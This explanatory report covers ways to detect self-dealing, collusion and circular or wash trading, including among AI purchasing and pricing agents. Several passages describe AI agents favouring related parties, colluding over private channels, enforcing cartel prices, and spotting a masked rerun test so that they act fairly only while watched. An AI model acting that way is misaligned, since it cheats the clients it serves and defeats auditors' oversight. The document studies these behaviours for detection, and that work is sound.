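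A test based on ownership alone is too narrow. It could miss C, because the operator owns C but works for the retailer without owning it. It would also miss copies of one agent. Suppose the operator supplies identical trading agents to the retailer and to an unrelated wholesaler, and the two copies trade with each other. The clients have no owner in common, but the operator wrote both agents' instructions and could move money from one client to the other by editing a line.

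Shared memory can remove the independence that bargaining requires. If C can read P's private notes, it can see the most that P is willing to pay and charge exactly that. This applies only to private memory, since reading the same public price list doesn't make two agents related.

A workable definition would therefore depend on control and financial interest. Two agents would be related parties if any of these were true:

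- The same person or organisation can change both agents' instructions, private memory or spending limits.
- One agent can do this to the other, for instance because it delegated the task.
- Anyone able to influence one agent's choices, including its developer, has a financial interest in the other's deals beyond the ordinary fee for running a model.

P and C meet the first and third conditions. The two copies meet the first, so the operator would have to tell both clients about the arrangement. A developer that trained P's model and also sold forecasts to P would meet the third, as would supplier A if it paid P's operator a kickback. Running on the same model would not by itself make B's agent related to P, but an auditor could still note the shared model as a reason to look more closely at the terms.

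The retailer's own two agents would count as related, even though their accidental trades do no harm. That is acceptable because the label is a reason to check the trades, not an accusation. Accountants already treat sales between two parts of one company this way, canceling them out when they combine the accounts.

To apply the definition, an auditor needs to know who can change each agent's instructions. A registry of agent identities might record this, but an operator could still hide C by registering it under someone else's name, with a new wallet and a separate server. The auditor might then find no tie to the operator and have to judge C by its prices.

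## Can unfair deals be spotted when the relationship is unknown?

An investigator who can't find out who owns C can still test whether the retailer got a fair deal, usually by comparing prices. The investigator can also track where a company's unexpected profits end up or, when the buyer is software, rerun the purchase with the seller's name removed. Investigators can use a suspicious result to decide where to look for an owner, though the result won't identify one.

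### Comparing prices

The obvious benchmark for C's forecasts is the 10 cents that A and B charge. The price C charges its other customers is also useful, unless C overcharges them all.

A price check works only if the goods are comparable. Suppose C delivers a forecast in one second while A and B take a minute, and buyers elsewhere pay 2 cents extra for that speed. That leaves only 1 cent of C's 3-cent premium unexplained, and the retailer's apparent loss falls from $300 a day to $100. An operator who expects a price check can make C's product slightly different from the others, so that the premium always seems justified.

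Price comparisons detect self-dealing on average. *Buy high, sell low* (Cheung, Qi and colleagues, 2009) examines 254 purchases and sales of assets in Hong Kong between 1998 and 2000. Listed companies paid more when buying from related parties than in similar arm's-length deals, and received less when selling to related parties. But the researchers already knew which deals involved related parties, and an average over many deals doesn't show that any particular price was unfair.

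Unusual deals may have no benchmark, and the PCAOB accepts that management may not know whether unrelated parties would have made the deal. If C sold the retailer a custom study of its own customers, no other seller would have a price for it, and an independent buyer might not have ordered one. Management still needs evidence if it writes only that it "believes" the terms were at arm's length.

### Following a profit shock

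*Tunneling* means moving value out of a company through deals that favour whoever controls it. *Ferreting Out Tunneling* (Bertrand, Mehta and Mullainathan, 2002) presents a test for it that needs no information about individual deals. The paper studies business groups, in which one family controls several separately traded companies but owns a much larger share of some than of others.

Suppose a controller owns 20% of company L and 80% of company H. Good news in L's industry should raise L's profit by $100. The controller moves $30 of that to H, perhaps by having L buy something from H at an inflated price. L reports a gain of $70, and H reports a gain of $30 although nothing has changed in its industry. The controller's share of that $30 rises from $6 to $24, while L's other shareholders lose $24. If the good news had been in H's industry, the controller would have had no reason to move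 money to L, so H would have reported the full $100 gain and L would have reported none.

To look for this pattern, Bertrand and colleagues first estimated what each company should have earned. They multiplied its assets by the average return on assets of the other companies in its industry. They then fitted this equation:

actual profit = a + b × predicted profit + c × (group × predicted profit) + controls

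"Group" is 1 for a company in a business group and 0 for a stand-alone company. The controls are size, age, year and any fixed differences between companies. For each extra dollar of predicted profit, a stand-alone company reports b dollars and a group company reports b + c. If stand-alone companies report the full dollar and group companies behave like L, b is 1 and c is −0.30. A second equation tests whether a company's profit also rises with the predicted profits of other companies in its group.

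The data covered Indian companies from 1989 to 1999, with about 18,600 yearly observations, 7,521 of them from group companies. The controller's exact stake was rarely public, so the study used the directors' shareholdings as a proxy.

| Prediction | Result in India |
|---|---|
| Group companies report less of an industry gain than stand-alone companies | 0.75 rupee per predicted rupee, compared with 1.05 |
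| The shortfall is larger where the controller owns less | Each extra percentage point of directors' shares raised the reported gain by about 0.03 rupee |
| A gain in one company also appears in others in its group | Each of the others gained about 0.011 rupee per rupee |
| This happens mainly when the gain arises where the controller owns little | 0.016 rupee if directors' holdings were below the group's median, about zero if above |
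| The money goes mostly to companies where the controller owns a lot | The company with the largest directors' stake gained 0.020 rupee and the others 0.012, but the difference could be chance |

The average group company belonged to a group of fifteen, so gains of only 0.011 rupee each add up to about 61% of the missing money. The rest may have been wasted or gone to private companies outside the data.

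The last prediction has the weakest support. When Bertrand and colleagues compared the top third of companies in each group with the rest, the estimates went slightly against the prediction. The researchers also considered whether group companies were simply helping each other through bad years, but that should move money in both directions, and companies with large directors' stakes had no more cash to lend than the others.

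Siegel and Choudhury objected in 2012 that the test can give the wrong answer unless it accounts for how companies compete. For example, if a group company spent more of a good year's income on advertising than a stand-alone rival did, its profit would rise less even though nobody had taken anything. The Indian results are open to this objection. Bertrand and colleagues defined operating profit as sales minus materials, energy and wages, and found that nearly all of the gap between group and stand-alone companies lay outside it. They took this as a sign that controllers were manipulating miscellaneous items, but advertising also falls outside operating profit under that definition.

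Differences in strategy don't so easily explain why the money reappears in other companies. Advertising by L would not raise H's profit, and it would be even less likely to do so only when the controller owns little of L. The objection therefore casts more doubt on how much money left L than on whether some of it reached other companies. H's gains could still be innocent, since H would also benefit from L's good year if it regularly supplied L.

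The main difficulty for P and C is that the test needs a list of which companies belong to which group. Without one, an investigator would have to test every possible pair and would get many coincidental matches, as with a search through supplier records. The method is better at measuring how much money a known group moves among its companies than at finding a hidden member.

### Rerunning the purchase without the name

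If someone has kept a copy of an AI agent, an investigator can make it repeat a deal without knowing who the other party is, which is impossible with the purchasing manager, who can't forget who owns the packaging firm. The investigator restores P to its state at the time of the deal, with the same instructions, memory and offers, and runs it once with C's name and once with a neutral alias. A language model's output is partly random, so the investigator has to repeat both runs many times.

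Suppose P bargains with C for batches of 100 forecasts, which A and B sell for $10.00 a batch. Each of 200 reruns is run twice, once with C's name shown to P and once with it hidden. P pays C an average of $10.40 when it sees the name and $10.00 when it doesn't. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how far chance typically moves it, is $0.08.

0.40 / 0.08 = 5

If the name made no difference, a gap of five standard errors would occur less than once in a million such tests. The 95% interval for the premium is 24 to 56 cents. A single rerun would have been useless, because with these figures the difference varies by about $1.13 between reruns.

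This result is more informative than a price comparison because it shows that C's name caused the higher price. The test also works when nobody else sells the product, but it doesn't show why the name matters. P might pay more because C has always delivered on time, and the retailer might be happy with that. The investigator could check by putting C's name on A's offer and by giving an unknown seller the same delivery record as C. If P pays extra for C's name regardless of the delivery record, reputation is no longer a good explanation.

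*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) did this with news. It asked language models to choose one of three articles on each of 3,855 events, with the publisher's name shown, hidden or swapped with another's. Swapping the names noticeably changed which articles the models chose, and telling the models not to favour any source made little difference. A separate test with products showed that preferring a name can be sensible. The models chose the electronics chain Best Buy in 97% of comparisons for electronics, but only 51% for groceries. The models were mostly small and are now dated, so the effects may be larger or smaller in current ones.

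The alias has to hide everything that identifies the seller. In an experiment in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026), agents in two arbitrary groups shared out points for ten rounds. Each agent then divided 10 points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and could keep some for itself. Hiding the group labels did not remove favouritism, because the agents remembered who belonged to which group. Giving the recipients new random names reduced favouritism to about zero on 14 of 15 OpenAI models. On Claude Haiku 4.5, it fell from 6.58 points to 0.11. For P, the investigator would therefore have to replace C's name, wallet address and web domain.

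A rerun also needs realistic stakes, because letting P spend unlimited imaginary money could exaggerate its bias. Among models that responded to a bare group label, the typical effect was about 6 points when Chen's agents lost nothing by giving points away, and about 2 points when they could keep them.

Without such interventions, it's hard to tell whether agents favour their own kind. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) compared how often agents in a simulated market sent misaligned emails to counterparties whose models came from the same provider as their own, and to all others. Under the main set of labels, the odds of a misaligned email were 12% higher when the provider was the same, with a plausible range from 26% lower to 68% higher. When a GPT model labelled the emails instead, the odds were 71% higher. Swapping the counterparties' identities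 while keeping everything else fixed would be a more direct test.

### When a rerun misleads

P may detect that it is in a test, because a rerun can't make a real payment and the date or network may look wrong. An operator who wanted to evade the check could have P favour C only when the payment system responds normally.

P may also identify C by the style of its offers, such as a phrase or layout that P has instructions to look for. The investigator can have another program rewrite every offer in the same plain form, but this might remove details that P had good reason to consider. The investigator should also vary the order in which offers arrive, because some agents tend to accept the first proposal.

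The agent may have changed since the deal. Developers update and retire models, and an agent's memory grows as it works. Chen's results show how much memory can matter. GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies during ordinary play, but after reading an invented history in which each group favoured its own members, it gave its own group 5.6 points more than the other. If an investigator reran P with an empty memory, it might look fair even if it was unfair when it made the purchase.

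Identical copies of an agent can give different answers even with the same inputs and random settings. In Tran and Yu's *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), pairs of copies agreed 94% to 98% of the time on the researchers' own servers, but only 23% to 45% of the time through OpenAI's online service. These disagreements don't bias the comparison, but they mean the investigator needs more reruns.

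A masked rerun that finds no difference is therefore weak evidence that P is honest. A large difference is much harder to explain away.

### Measuring what a coalition gains

In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether some members of a team of agents gain at the others' expense. The agents worked on shared tasks such as dividing up software jobs, scheduling hospital patients and arranging meetings. They discussed each task over several rounds and then made their choices. Every combination of choices had a known score, so the researchers could measure the team's *regret*, the gap between its score and the best possible one.

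Team regret doesn't detect when a coalition takes more for itself without lowering the team's total, so the researchers also calculated each agent's own regret, which is how much more it could have scored by changing only its own choice. *Coalition advantage* is the outsiders' average regret minus the coalition members' average regret. If each outsider missed out on 4 points and each coalition member on 1, the advantage is 3.

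The hospital task showed why the second measure is necessary. Some coalitions had instructions to benefit themselves without being noticed. When such a coalition included the agent that distributed supplies, team regret stayed close to what it was with honest agents, but the coalition usually came out ahead. Coalitions of ordinary departments were less successful because they controlled less.

In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel without telling them to collude. Coalition advantage rose for 11 of 19 models, which is weak evidence of collusion because nine or ten would be expected by chance. The average increase was 0.31 points, with a 95% interval from −0.52 to 1.19. An AI judge did rate the agents' messages as more collusive, however. When the agents were told to maximise their joint score, the advantage rose for 15 of the 19 models. Without such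 instructions, GPT-4.1-mini gained 2.18 points from the private channel in a longer test of 50 runs (0.07 to 4.30), but the researchers had picked it for that test because it scored high in the first one.

To use this method on a real market, an investigator has to know the best possible outcome and who is in the coalition. The retailer could estimate the best outcome for P, since buying from A or B would save 3 cents a forecast. But the retailer doesn't know that P's operator and C form a coalition, and the method can't detect it. The researchers also didn't measure whether the agents recognised they were being tested.

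### High prices without a cartel

Comparing C's price with A's and B's works only if A and B compete with each other. If all three charge 13 cents, C's price looks fair. The retailer may suspect collusion, but the high price alone doesn't prove it, because the sellers might all have high costs or their pricing agents might set prices badly.

Tran and Yu found an extreme case of the latter. They put two copies of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, in competition in a simulated market. Without any training for the task, the copies charged far more than a monopolist would. They earned only 13% of the profit that ordinary competitors would have made, and neither reacted to the other's prices.

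Each seller in a cartel could earn more by undercutting the others, so the high price lasts only if the others punish price cuts enough to make them unprofitable. Tran and Yu test for such punishment by copying a running market and forcing one seller in the copy to cut its price for a single period. They then compare the rival's next moves in the copy and in the original. If both sellers charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, a rival that also drops to 1.63 has followed the cut in full. A competitor that only wants to maximise its current profit would still follow 29% to 44% of a cut, so a response counts as enforcement only if it is larger than that and leaves the seller that cut its price worse off.

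The researchers trained copies of the same small model against two kinds of rival. One rival copied the agent's last price, and the agent learned to keep prices high. The other repeatedly undercut the agent, which learned to match the cuts. They then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself. Both pairs charged about twice their costs and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. When one seller in the first pair cut its price by 10%, the other seller did not respond, and the cut was profitable. In the second pair, the other seller matched the cut, and the first seller lost money.

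An auditor who saw only prices and profits could not have distinguished the two pairs, yet only the second was enforcing a cartel. The enforcement was also fragile, since it appeared in four of nine training runs and price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. The distinction matters because breaking up an agreement would not stop agents that overprice by habit.

Models without this training rarely punished price cuts. Tran and Yu tested nine set-ups in the pricing game, and only GPT-5.2 punished them, and it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Other models often set high prices for a simpler reason. They seem to have been reacting to the numbers in their instructions, since expressing all prices in a unit ten times larger shifted the results in six of seven tests. Several models also wrote about price wars but never started one.

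The test could miss a cartel that ignores a single price cut and punishes only repeated ones. The test also requires a market that someone can copy, and real sellers are unlikely to hand over their agents. An investigator might have to build a replica, or compare price cuts across similar markets, which would give a less certain answer.

Common ownership is a bigger problem for detecting self-dealing. If P's operator secretly owned B as well as C, it could set both prices and would have no need to punish either seller. The test would show no enforcement, even though B and C were not competing. To discover the common ownership, the investigator would have to trace where the money goes after the sellers receive it.

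## How is circular trading detected?

*Circular trading* is a chain of transactions that returns money to where it started, creating volume without real trade. An investigator may find it by following C's takings. P's purchases from C aren't circular by themselves, because the retailer's money ends up with the operator and stays there. But the operator could have its own agents buy forecasts from C at 13 cents and then return the money to them. C would then seem to have other customers willing to pay that price, making the price comparison unreliable. To expose the scheme, the investigator has to find the loop among many ordinary payments.

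### Why people trade in circles

Companies use circular trading to inflate their revenue. According to the SEC, three executives of Homestore, an American property website, had the company overpay suppliers. The suppliers spent the money on advertising from two media companies, and the media companies bought advertising from Homestore, which recorded its own cash as revenue.

In a 2003 report to Congress, the SEC reviewed its enforcement work on financial reporting over the five years to July 2002. Of 227 investigations that led to action, 19 (about 8%) involved improper accounting for round trips or barter. The SEC didn't separate the two, and the count leaves out Homestore, whose case came two months after that period ended. The count also covers only the schemes the SEC caught.

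Some loops are shorter. The SEC alleged that Unify, a software company, gave customers the money to buy its products, sometimes as an investment, and overstated its quarterly revenue by 61% to 150%. The customers did pay, so an auditor who checked only for payment would have found nothing wrong.

Tax evaders use circular trading to hide other fraudulent transactions. Under India's goods and services tax (GST), each business charges tax on its sales, subtracts the tax it paid on its purchases and sends the government the difference. A manufacturer that paid $100 in tax on materials and collected $120 from a retailer owes $20. *Representation Learning on Graphs to Identifying Circular Trading* (Mehta, Bhargava and colleagues, 2022) describes how dealers cheat. A dealer sells to consumers without an invoice and keeps the tax, then issues a false invoice to another business, which uses it to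 claim a deduction. To hide these deals, the group sets up shell companies and reports many more fake sales among them. The fake sales cost almost nothing in tax, because the tax each company collects on them cancels the tax it pays.

Traders can make an asset look popular by buying it from themselves, and an exchange may join in to improve its own ranking. Cong, Li and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Crypto Wash Trading* that a cryptocurrency exchange moves up 46 places in a widely used ranking by faking 70% of its volume.

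### Finding the loops

Investigators usually start by turning the records into a directed graph, with an arrow from payer to payee for each payment. A program then looks for *strongly connected* groups, in which the arrows lead from any account to any other, directly or through other accounts. Every loop lies entirely inside one such group, so investigators can ignore accounts that belong to none. The search is fast even on large graphs.

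Listing the individual loops is much harder because there can be so many. Ten accounts that have all paid one another form 1.1 million loops, and twenty form about 350 quadrillion. *Fast Parallel Algorithms for Enumeration of Simple, Temporal, and Hop-Constrained Cycles* (Blanuša, Atasu and Ienne, 2023) describes three ways to narrow the search. A program can look only for loops whose payments follow one another in time, loops that finish within a set time window, or loops with no more than a set number of payments.

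Netting can detect circular trading without listing each loop of payments. The investigator adds up what each account received and subtracts what it paid. If a group of accounts traded heavily for a week and every balance ended where it began, the trading had no net effect. This takes little computation, but the investigator must first choose the group and the time window, and the result doesn't show which payments formed the loop.

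### A loop with a leak

Suppose A, B and C are now three accounts in some other market. A pays B $100, B pays C $100, and C pays A $98 and an outsider $2. The most that can have gone all the way round is $98, the smallest of the three payments in the loop. Subtracting $98 from each of them removes the loop:

| Payment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | $100 | $2 |
| B to C | $100 | $2 |
| C to A | $98 | $0 |
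| C to the outsider | $2 | $2 |
| **Gross volume** | **$300** | **$6** |

The remaining $6 is $2 counted three times as it passes from A to B to C to the outsider. Netting gives the same result, with A down $2, the outsider up $2, and B and C unchanged.

Suppose A pays B $100, B pays C $100, and C pays A $98 and another company $2. A rule that flags only perfectly closed loops would miss this one because $2 leaves it. A tolerance of 1% of the average payment, or about $1, is still too strict. A tolerance of 3% would catch the loop, but it would also flag three honest businesses that made the same payments. For example, A might be a caterer that pays B for printed menus, while B pays C for bookkeeping and C pays A for a staff lunch and a bus company for transport. The investigator would therefore have to check whether the menus, bookkeeping and lunch were actually provided.

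### Clearing fake sales out of tax records

Mathews, Mehta and colleagues (2017), in *An algorithmic approach to handle circular trading in commercial taxing system*, used this kind of subtraction on tax records from the Indian state of Telangana. The records came from the value-added tax that preceded GST, and each arrow in their graph carries the tax on a sale. Their program works as follows:

1. Sort the sales by date and add them one at a time to an empty graph.
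2. When a new sale completes one or more loops, find the loop whose largest and smallest tax amounts are closest together.
3. Remove that loop by subtraction.
4. Repeat until no loops remain, then add the next sale.

Loops often share a sale, so the order in which they are removed affects what is left. Mathews and colleagues first remove the loop whose sale amounts are most similar, because fraudsters choose the fake amounts so that tax paid and tax collected cancel out. A real trader normally adds some value before reselling.

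The program finds the most even loop without checking every loop. It first finds and records the route back from buyer to seller whose smallest sale is as large as possible. It then deletes every sale at least as large as the biggest one on that route and searches again. When no route remains, it compares the recorded routes and picks the one that makes the most even loop.

Mathews and colleagues write that the program subtracts the difference between the loop's largest and smallest amounts, which looks like a slip in the description. In the example above, that difference is only $2, so the loop would remain. If all the amounts were equal, the difference would be zero and the program would never finish. Subtracting the smallest amount instead does break the loop.

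The test case was eight dealers the authorities already knew were trading in circles. With the circular trades removed, tax officials could study the remaining sales alongside the dealers' purchases from outside the state. The dealers had bought goods worth 7.98 billion rupees and paid 44.7 million in tax. The officials concluded that the dealers owed 311 million and had evaded more than 85% of it, mainly by inventing exports and sales to other states. The case shows that the program can help once an investigation is under way, but not how well it would find a circle that nobody suspected.

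The program is also slow. In the worst case, its running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of sales, so ten times as many sales could take a thousand times as long.

Mehta and colleagues had 77.8 million invoices from 388,448 taxpayers, so they first looked for small groups worth examining. A program called node2vec takes many random walks through the graph, moving from each taxpayer to one of its trading partners. It then assigns similar coordinates to taxpayers that often appear on the same walks. A second program, DBSCAN, finds dense clusters of taxpayers in these coordinates. An investigator can then remove the loops inside each cluster with an earlier program similar to the 2017 one.

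Mehta and colleagues report that they found several communities of circular traders, but they don't say how many, or whether the authorities confirmed any of them. They also say their invoices run up to December 2022, which can't be right, because the paper came out four months earlier. A cluster on this map shows only that some businesses trade mostly with one another, as honest suppliers to the same factory might.

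### Fake trades on crypto exchanges

Much of the recent work on wash trading concerns cryptocurrency exchanges. Centralised exchanges keep trades in their own books and rarely publish who made them. Researchers therefore have to rely on indirect statistical evidence, according to *Detecting unusual trading patterns on cryptocurrency exchanges by means of complexity measures* (2026).

Cong and colleagues used three statistical tests to check whether trades on 29 exchanges in 2019 showed the patterns expected of genuine trading. The first digits of trade sizes should follow a distribution found in many kinds of natural data, in which about 30% of numbers begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9. Trades should also cluster at round amounts, which people prefer, and very large trades should become rarer at a predictable rate as their size increases. Exchanges with a New York licence showed these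 patterns, while the less prominent unregulated exchanges failed more than 60% of the tests.

To estimate how much trading was fake, Cong and colleagues measured the ratio of unrounded to round trades on the licensed exchanges. On unregulated exchanges, they counted unrounded trades above that ratio as fake, because programs that generate fake trades seldom use round numbers. By this measure, 77.5% of the volume on the average unregulated exchange was fake. The estimate is too high if those exchanges attract more legitimate trading programs than the licensed ones do. After the researchers adjusted for visible differences between exchanges, the figure for the less prominent ones was still above 70%. The method can't identify which individual trades are fake.

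Decentralised exchanges settle trades on a blockchain, where anyone can follow individual accounts. Victor and Weintraud (2021), in *Detecting and Quantifying Wash Trading on Decentralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges*, studied 8.9 million trades on two of them, IDEX and EtherDelta. They looked for strongly connected groups of accounts that turned up at least 100 times. Within each group, they searched windows of an hour, a day and a week for sets of trades that changed each account's balance by no more than 1% of the average trade. Trying every combination of trades would have taken far too long, so their program tested all the trades in a window, dropped the last one and tested again.

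Victor and Weintraud found $159 million of wash trades and call this a lower bound, because their settings were strict. Almost half came from accounts that traded with themselves. They consider those cases beyond dispute, although a careless trading agent can also match its own orders, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did in simulation. Trade sizes on both exchanges looked natural, perhaps partly because only 1% to 4% of the trades were fake, so statistical tests like those of Cong and colleagues would probably have missed the wash trading.

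### Without a closed loop

Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, dropped the requirement that a loop must close. They studied Polymarket, where people bet on events by buying shares that pay $1 if they are right. Wash traders there tend to sell soon after they buy, and they trade mostly with other wallets that do the same. Each wallet starts with a score from 0 to 1, which is the share of its trading that took place in markets where it sold out at least once. A program then updates all the scores repeatedly until they settle:

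new score = ½ × starting score + ½ × average score of trading partners

Suppose two wallets always sell out, so both start with a score of 1. One belongs to an honest day trader whose partners average 0.5, and its score settles at 0.75. The other does 95% of its trading with wallets that score about 1 and the rest with wallets that score 0.5, so its score stays near 0.99. The program flags a trade if the wallets on both sides score above a cut-off, which it sets between 0.8 and 0.99 for each betting market.

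Sirolly and colleagues flagged 24% of all shares traded on Polymarket from November 2022 to October 2025, with a peak of about 60% in December 2024. When Sirolly and colleagues ran Victor and Weintraud's method on the same data, it found only 26.5% of the flagged volume. They had removed the method's 100-repetition rule, which should have raised that share, but they used only one-hour windows, which should have lowered it.

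The closed-loop method fails when outsiders trade with the group. In one market, two wallets passed the same 7,291 shares back and forth 90 times in half an hour, until an outsider's order came between theirs and left the loop open. In another, 95 shares passed through a chain of 985 trades among 16 wallets, but the first wallet had bought them from an outsider and the last sold them to outsiders.

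Some of the groups that Sirolly and colleagues identified show how differently the two methods perform:

| Group | Wallets | Trading within the group | Share of that flagged by scores | Share flagged by closed loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAY | 200 | 99.8% | 100% | 89.4% |
| Fantasy | 514 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 5.7% |
| TwoTrade | 890 | 99.8% | 8.7% | 72.2% |
| Lander | 109,142 | 94.1% | 93.3% | 0.0% |

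The scores did badly only on TwoTrade, whose wallets traded in triangles, most of them in just one. When a triangle failed to close, some wallets were left holding shares and got a starting score of zero, which lowered the other wallets' scores.

Other estimates for Polymarket are far lower. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) counted little more than direct self-trades and quick reversals, and found a median of 0.97% across 600 markets. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) searched for loops of up to five steps and found a share of zero to four decimal places in every category of its main comparison. The studies cover different markets and periods, so differences in method explain only part of the gap.

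### Checking results without confirmed cases

Nobody has a list of proven wash trades on Polymarket, so Sirolly and colleagues looked for independent signs of common ownership. One sign was direct transfers of money between wallets. They traced the funding of a network of 1,028 wallets back to a single wallet. The network had traded $407 million, almost entirely in sports markets, and lost $511 overall. The scores flagged 99.9% of its internal trading.

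High-scoring wallets were also more likely to sell unusually soon after buying, a pattern the program didn't use in its scoring. Among wallets that had ever sold out of a position, 44% of the high scorers typically did so within a minute of buying, compared with 6% of the low scorers.

These checks are better at revealing missed wash trades than false alarms. The researchers chose their test groups partly because the groups already looked suspicious. In a market with few traders, two strangers can easily end up buying from and selling to each other, and their trades may be flagged by mistake. Scoring each wallet on its trades in all markets makes this mistake less likely, but nobody knows how many of the flagged trades outside the test groups were honest.

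The best data researchers have had for checking detection methods against known wash trades are leaked records from Mt. Gox, a defunct bitcoin exchange. The records show trades in which the buyer and seller were the same account, amounting to 1.4% of bitcoin volume from 2011 to 2013. Aloosh and Li used these trades to evaluate the statistical tests of Cong and colleagues, who regard the result as support for their method. However, the leak confirmed only the simplest kind of wash trade, not trades between separate accounts with the same owner.

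### What hides a circle

Loops are common in honest business, and some firms even invoice themselves for tax reasons. *Firm-level supply chains to minimize unemployment and economic losses* (2023) used tax records to map sales between Hungarian firms and describes a network with many loops. In *Italian Business-to-Business Invoicing Data*, Astuti and Piras (2026) used electronic invoices from 2019 to map 59 million trading links among 1.64 million firms, and found that fewer than six steps connect almost any two of them. An investigator who treated every loop in such a network as suspicious would have far too many suspects.

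A loop is also hidden if one payment is missing from the records. If C repaid A's $98 from a bank account, a blockchain would show the money going from A to B to C and stopping there. Sirolly and colleagues could not trace money that wallets sent through a large exchange such as Binance, which pools its customers' funds.

C could instead repay A in goods or services. In another case from the SEC's report, the software company Critical Path recorded $3.09 million of revenue from a customer after agreeing to buy about $4 million of software and services from that customer. To judge such a swap, an investigator has to value what each side delivered. Critical Path had never established a fair value for what either side delivered.

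Delaying a payment can also hide a loop. If C waits eight days before paying A, a search with a one-week window misses the loop. A wider window would catch it, but would also include more honest trade and take more computing time. Blanuša and colleagues divided the search among 256 processor cores and cut the time almost in proportion to the number of cores. That makes large graphs more manageable, but the number of loops can grow much faster than anyone can add processors.

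### When accounts and trades cost almost nothing

Limiting a search to short loops can miss circular trading through wallets, which are cheap to create and don't each involve another person who could report the operator. An operator could send money through 50 wallets and escape any five-step limit. One reason for such limits is that long loops are riskier when they involve more people. Mathews and colleagues found only two to eight dealers in each Indian circle, because every fictitious dealer requires someone's identity details and adds to the risk. Blanuša and colleagues similarly note that money launderers avoid long loops for fear of getting caught.

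An operator could also use each wallet only once, so that no group turns up 100 times. *High-Frequency Market Manipulation Detection with a Markov-modulated Hawkes process* (2025) points out that blocking self-trades doesn't stop a trader who uses many accounts.

Low fees increase the computation needed to detect circular trading. Victor and Weintraud calculated that the wash traders on IDEX and EtherDelta paid about $478,000 in exchange fees, or 0.3% of what they traded. Polymarket charged no trading fees during the period that Sirolly and colleagues studied. If trades are free, an agent can split one transfer into thousands of tiny ones, which gives a detection program many more arrows and loops to search.

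Legitimate trading loops may also become more common if agents routinely buy data and computing time from one another. Agents would find it easier to repay each other in kind, since one can give another computing time in seconds.

The detection problems caused by long delays and payments outside the ledger should get worse more slowly. Waiting a month to close a loop ties up money for that month, however cheap the wallets are. Identity checks make it risky to move money outside the ledger through banks and large exchanges.

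Netting a whole group of wallets works better than tracing individual loops when accounts are cheap to open, because money that passes through 50 wallets must still come back to its owner. The same idea underlies value closure, a test of whether money paid inside a cluster of agents' wallets stays there. But the investigator has to know which wallets belong together, and the operator can deliberately leave the books slightly unbalanced. One Polymarket wallet, called monasa, bought and sold the same 12,000 shares 280 times but always kept about 3,000. The scores flagged none of its trades. Sirolly and colleagues expect more wash traders to do the same if exchanges adopt their method.

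## How much human fraud do these methods catch?

Tips uncovered more of the human frauds known to investigators than any other source did. The main collection of cases is *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body. It covers 2,402 frauds in 143 countries that people committed against the organisations they worked for. The case of the purchasing manager who secretly owned the packaging firm would come under conflicts of interest.

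### Who notices first

| How the fraud first came to light | Share of cases | Median time it had lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
| Review by managers | 13% | 12 months |
| Examination of documents | 5% | 12 months |
| Reconciliation of accounts | 5% | 8 months |
| Accident | 4% | 12 months |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3% | 7 months |
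| External audit | 2% | 18 months |
| Notification by police | 2% | 24 months |

Employees sent 55% of the tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%. The median fraud across all cases lasted 12 months.

External auditors audited the accounts of 83% of the victims, so lack of access does not explain why they missed these frauds. Even if every fraud they discovered was at one of those organisations, they found only about 2% of the frauds there. The size of the frauds is one likely reason, since the median loss of $104,000 may be too small to matter to a large company's accounts.

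Automated monitoring was less common. About half the victims (49%) analysed their data for signs of fraud, so by the same reasoning monitoring made the first discovery in at most about 6% of their cases. The purchasing manager's invoices were genuine, and a program can examine only the records, so it lacks the information available to a clerk who wonders why every box comes from the same firm.

Monitoring may still help to end frauds sooner. Victims that used it lost a median of $70,000 over 9 months, compared with $150,000 over 16 months for those that didn't. But ACFE found lower losses with all 18 of the anti-fraud controls it asked about. Organisations with a code of conduct lost half as much as those without one, which is almost as large a difference as for monitoring. The code alone is unlikely to have caused that. Well-run organisations probably have more controls and also catch fraud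 faster for other reasons.

### Accomplices and warning signs

Lone fraudsters committed 51% of the frauds, with a median loss of $55,000. The median loss was $125,000 for two people and $324,000 for three or more. The median duration was 12 months whatever the number of people, even though larger groups have more members who could talk. Groups of three or more therefore stole faster, at about $27,000 a month compared with $4,600 for a lone fraudster. ACFE suggests that accomplices find it easier to get around controls. For example, a rule that one employee orders goods and another approves the payment is useless if both are in on the scheme.

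In 84% of cases, the perpetrator had shown at least one of 20 behavioural warning signs. The most common were living beyond their means (39%), financial difficulties (29%) and unusual closeness to a supplier or customer (17%). However, the examiners were describing people they already believed were guilty, and nobody asked how many honest colleagues showed the same signs. Without that figure, an employer can't calculate how much more suspicious to be of an employee who shows one.

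### Only the frauds that someone found

ACFE asked each examiner about the largest fraud they had finished investigating between January 2024 and September 2025, and accepted a case only if the examiner was reasonably sure who did it. The data therefore leave out undetected and unsolved frauds, and most small ones. The lack of small frauds probably makes automated monitoring look less effective than it is, because a fraud that a program stops in its first week will rarely be an examiner's largest case.

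Outside auditors revealed a larger share of the frauds in a different set of cases. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* examined reported frauds at large American companies from 1996 to 2004. Employees revealed 19% of them, industry regulators 16%, auditors 14%, the media 14% and the SEC 6%. These were frauds by companies, often in the accounts themselves, so auditors had a better chance of finding them than of finding a dishonest purchasing manager, but they still missed most of them.

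Beasley and colleagues found a similar pattern in a COSO-sponsored study of companies that the SEC had accused of accounting fraud. Auditors had given virtually all of them an unqualified opinion, meaning approval, on their last set of falsified accounts. The median fraud lasted 24 months. The result is partly due to how the cases were chosen. If an auditor makes a company correct a false figure before publication, there may be no falsified accounts for the SEC to pursue. The study therefore can't show how many frauds auditors prevented, but it does show that an unqualified opinion is poor evidence of honesty.

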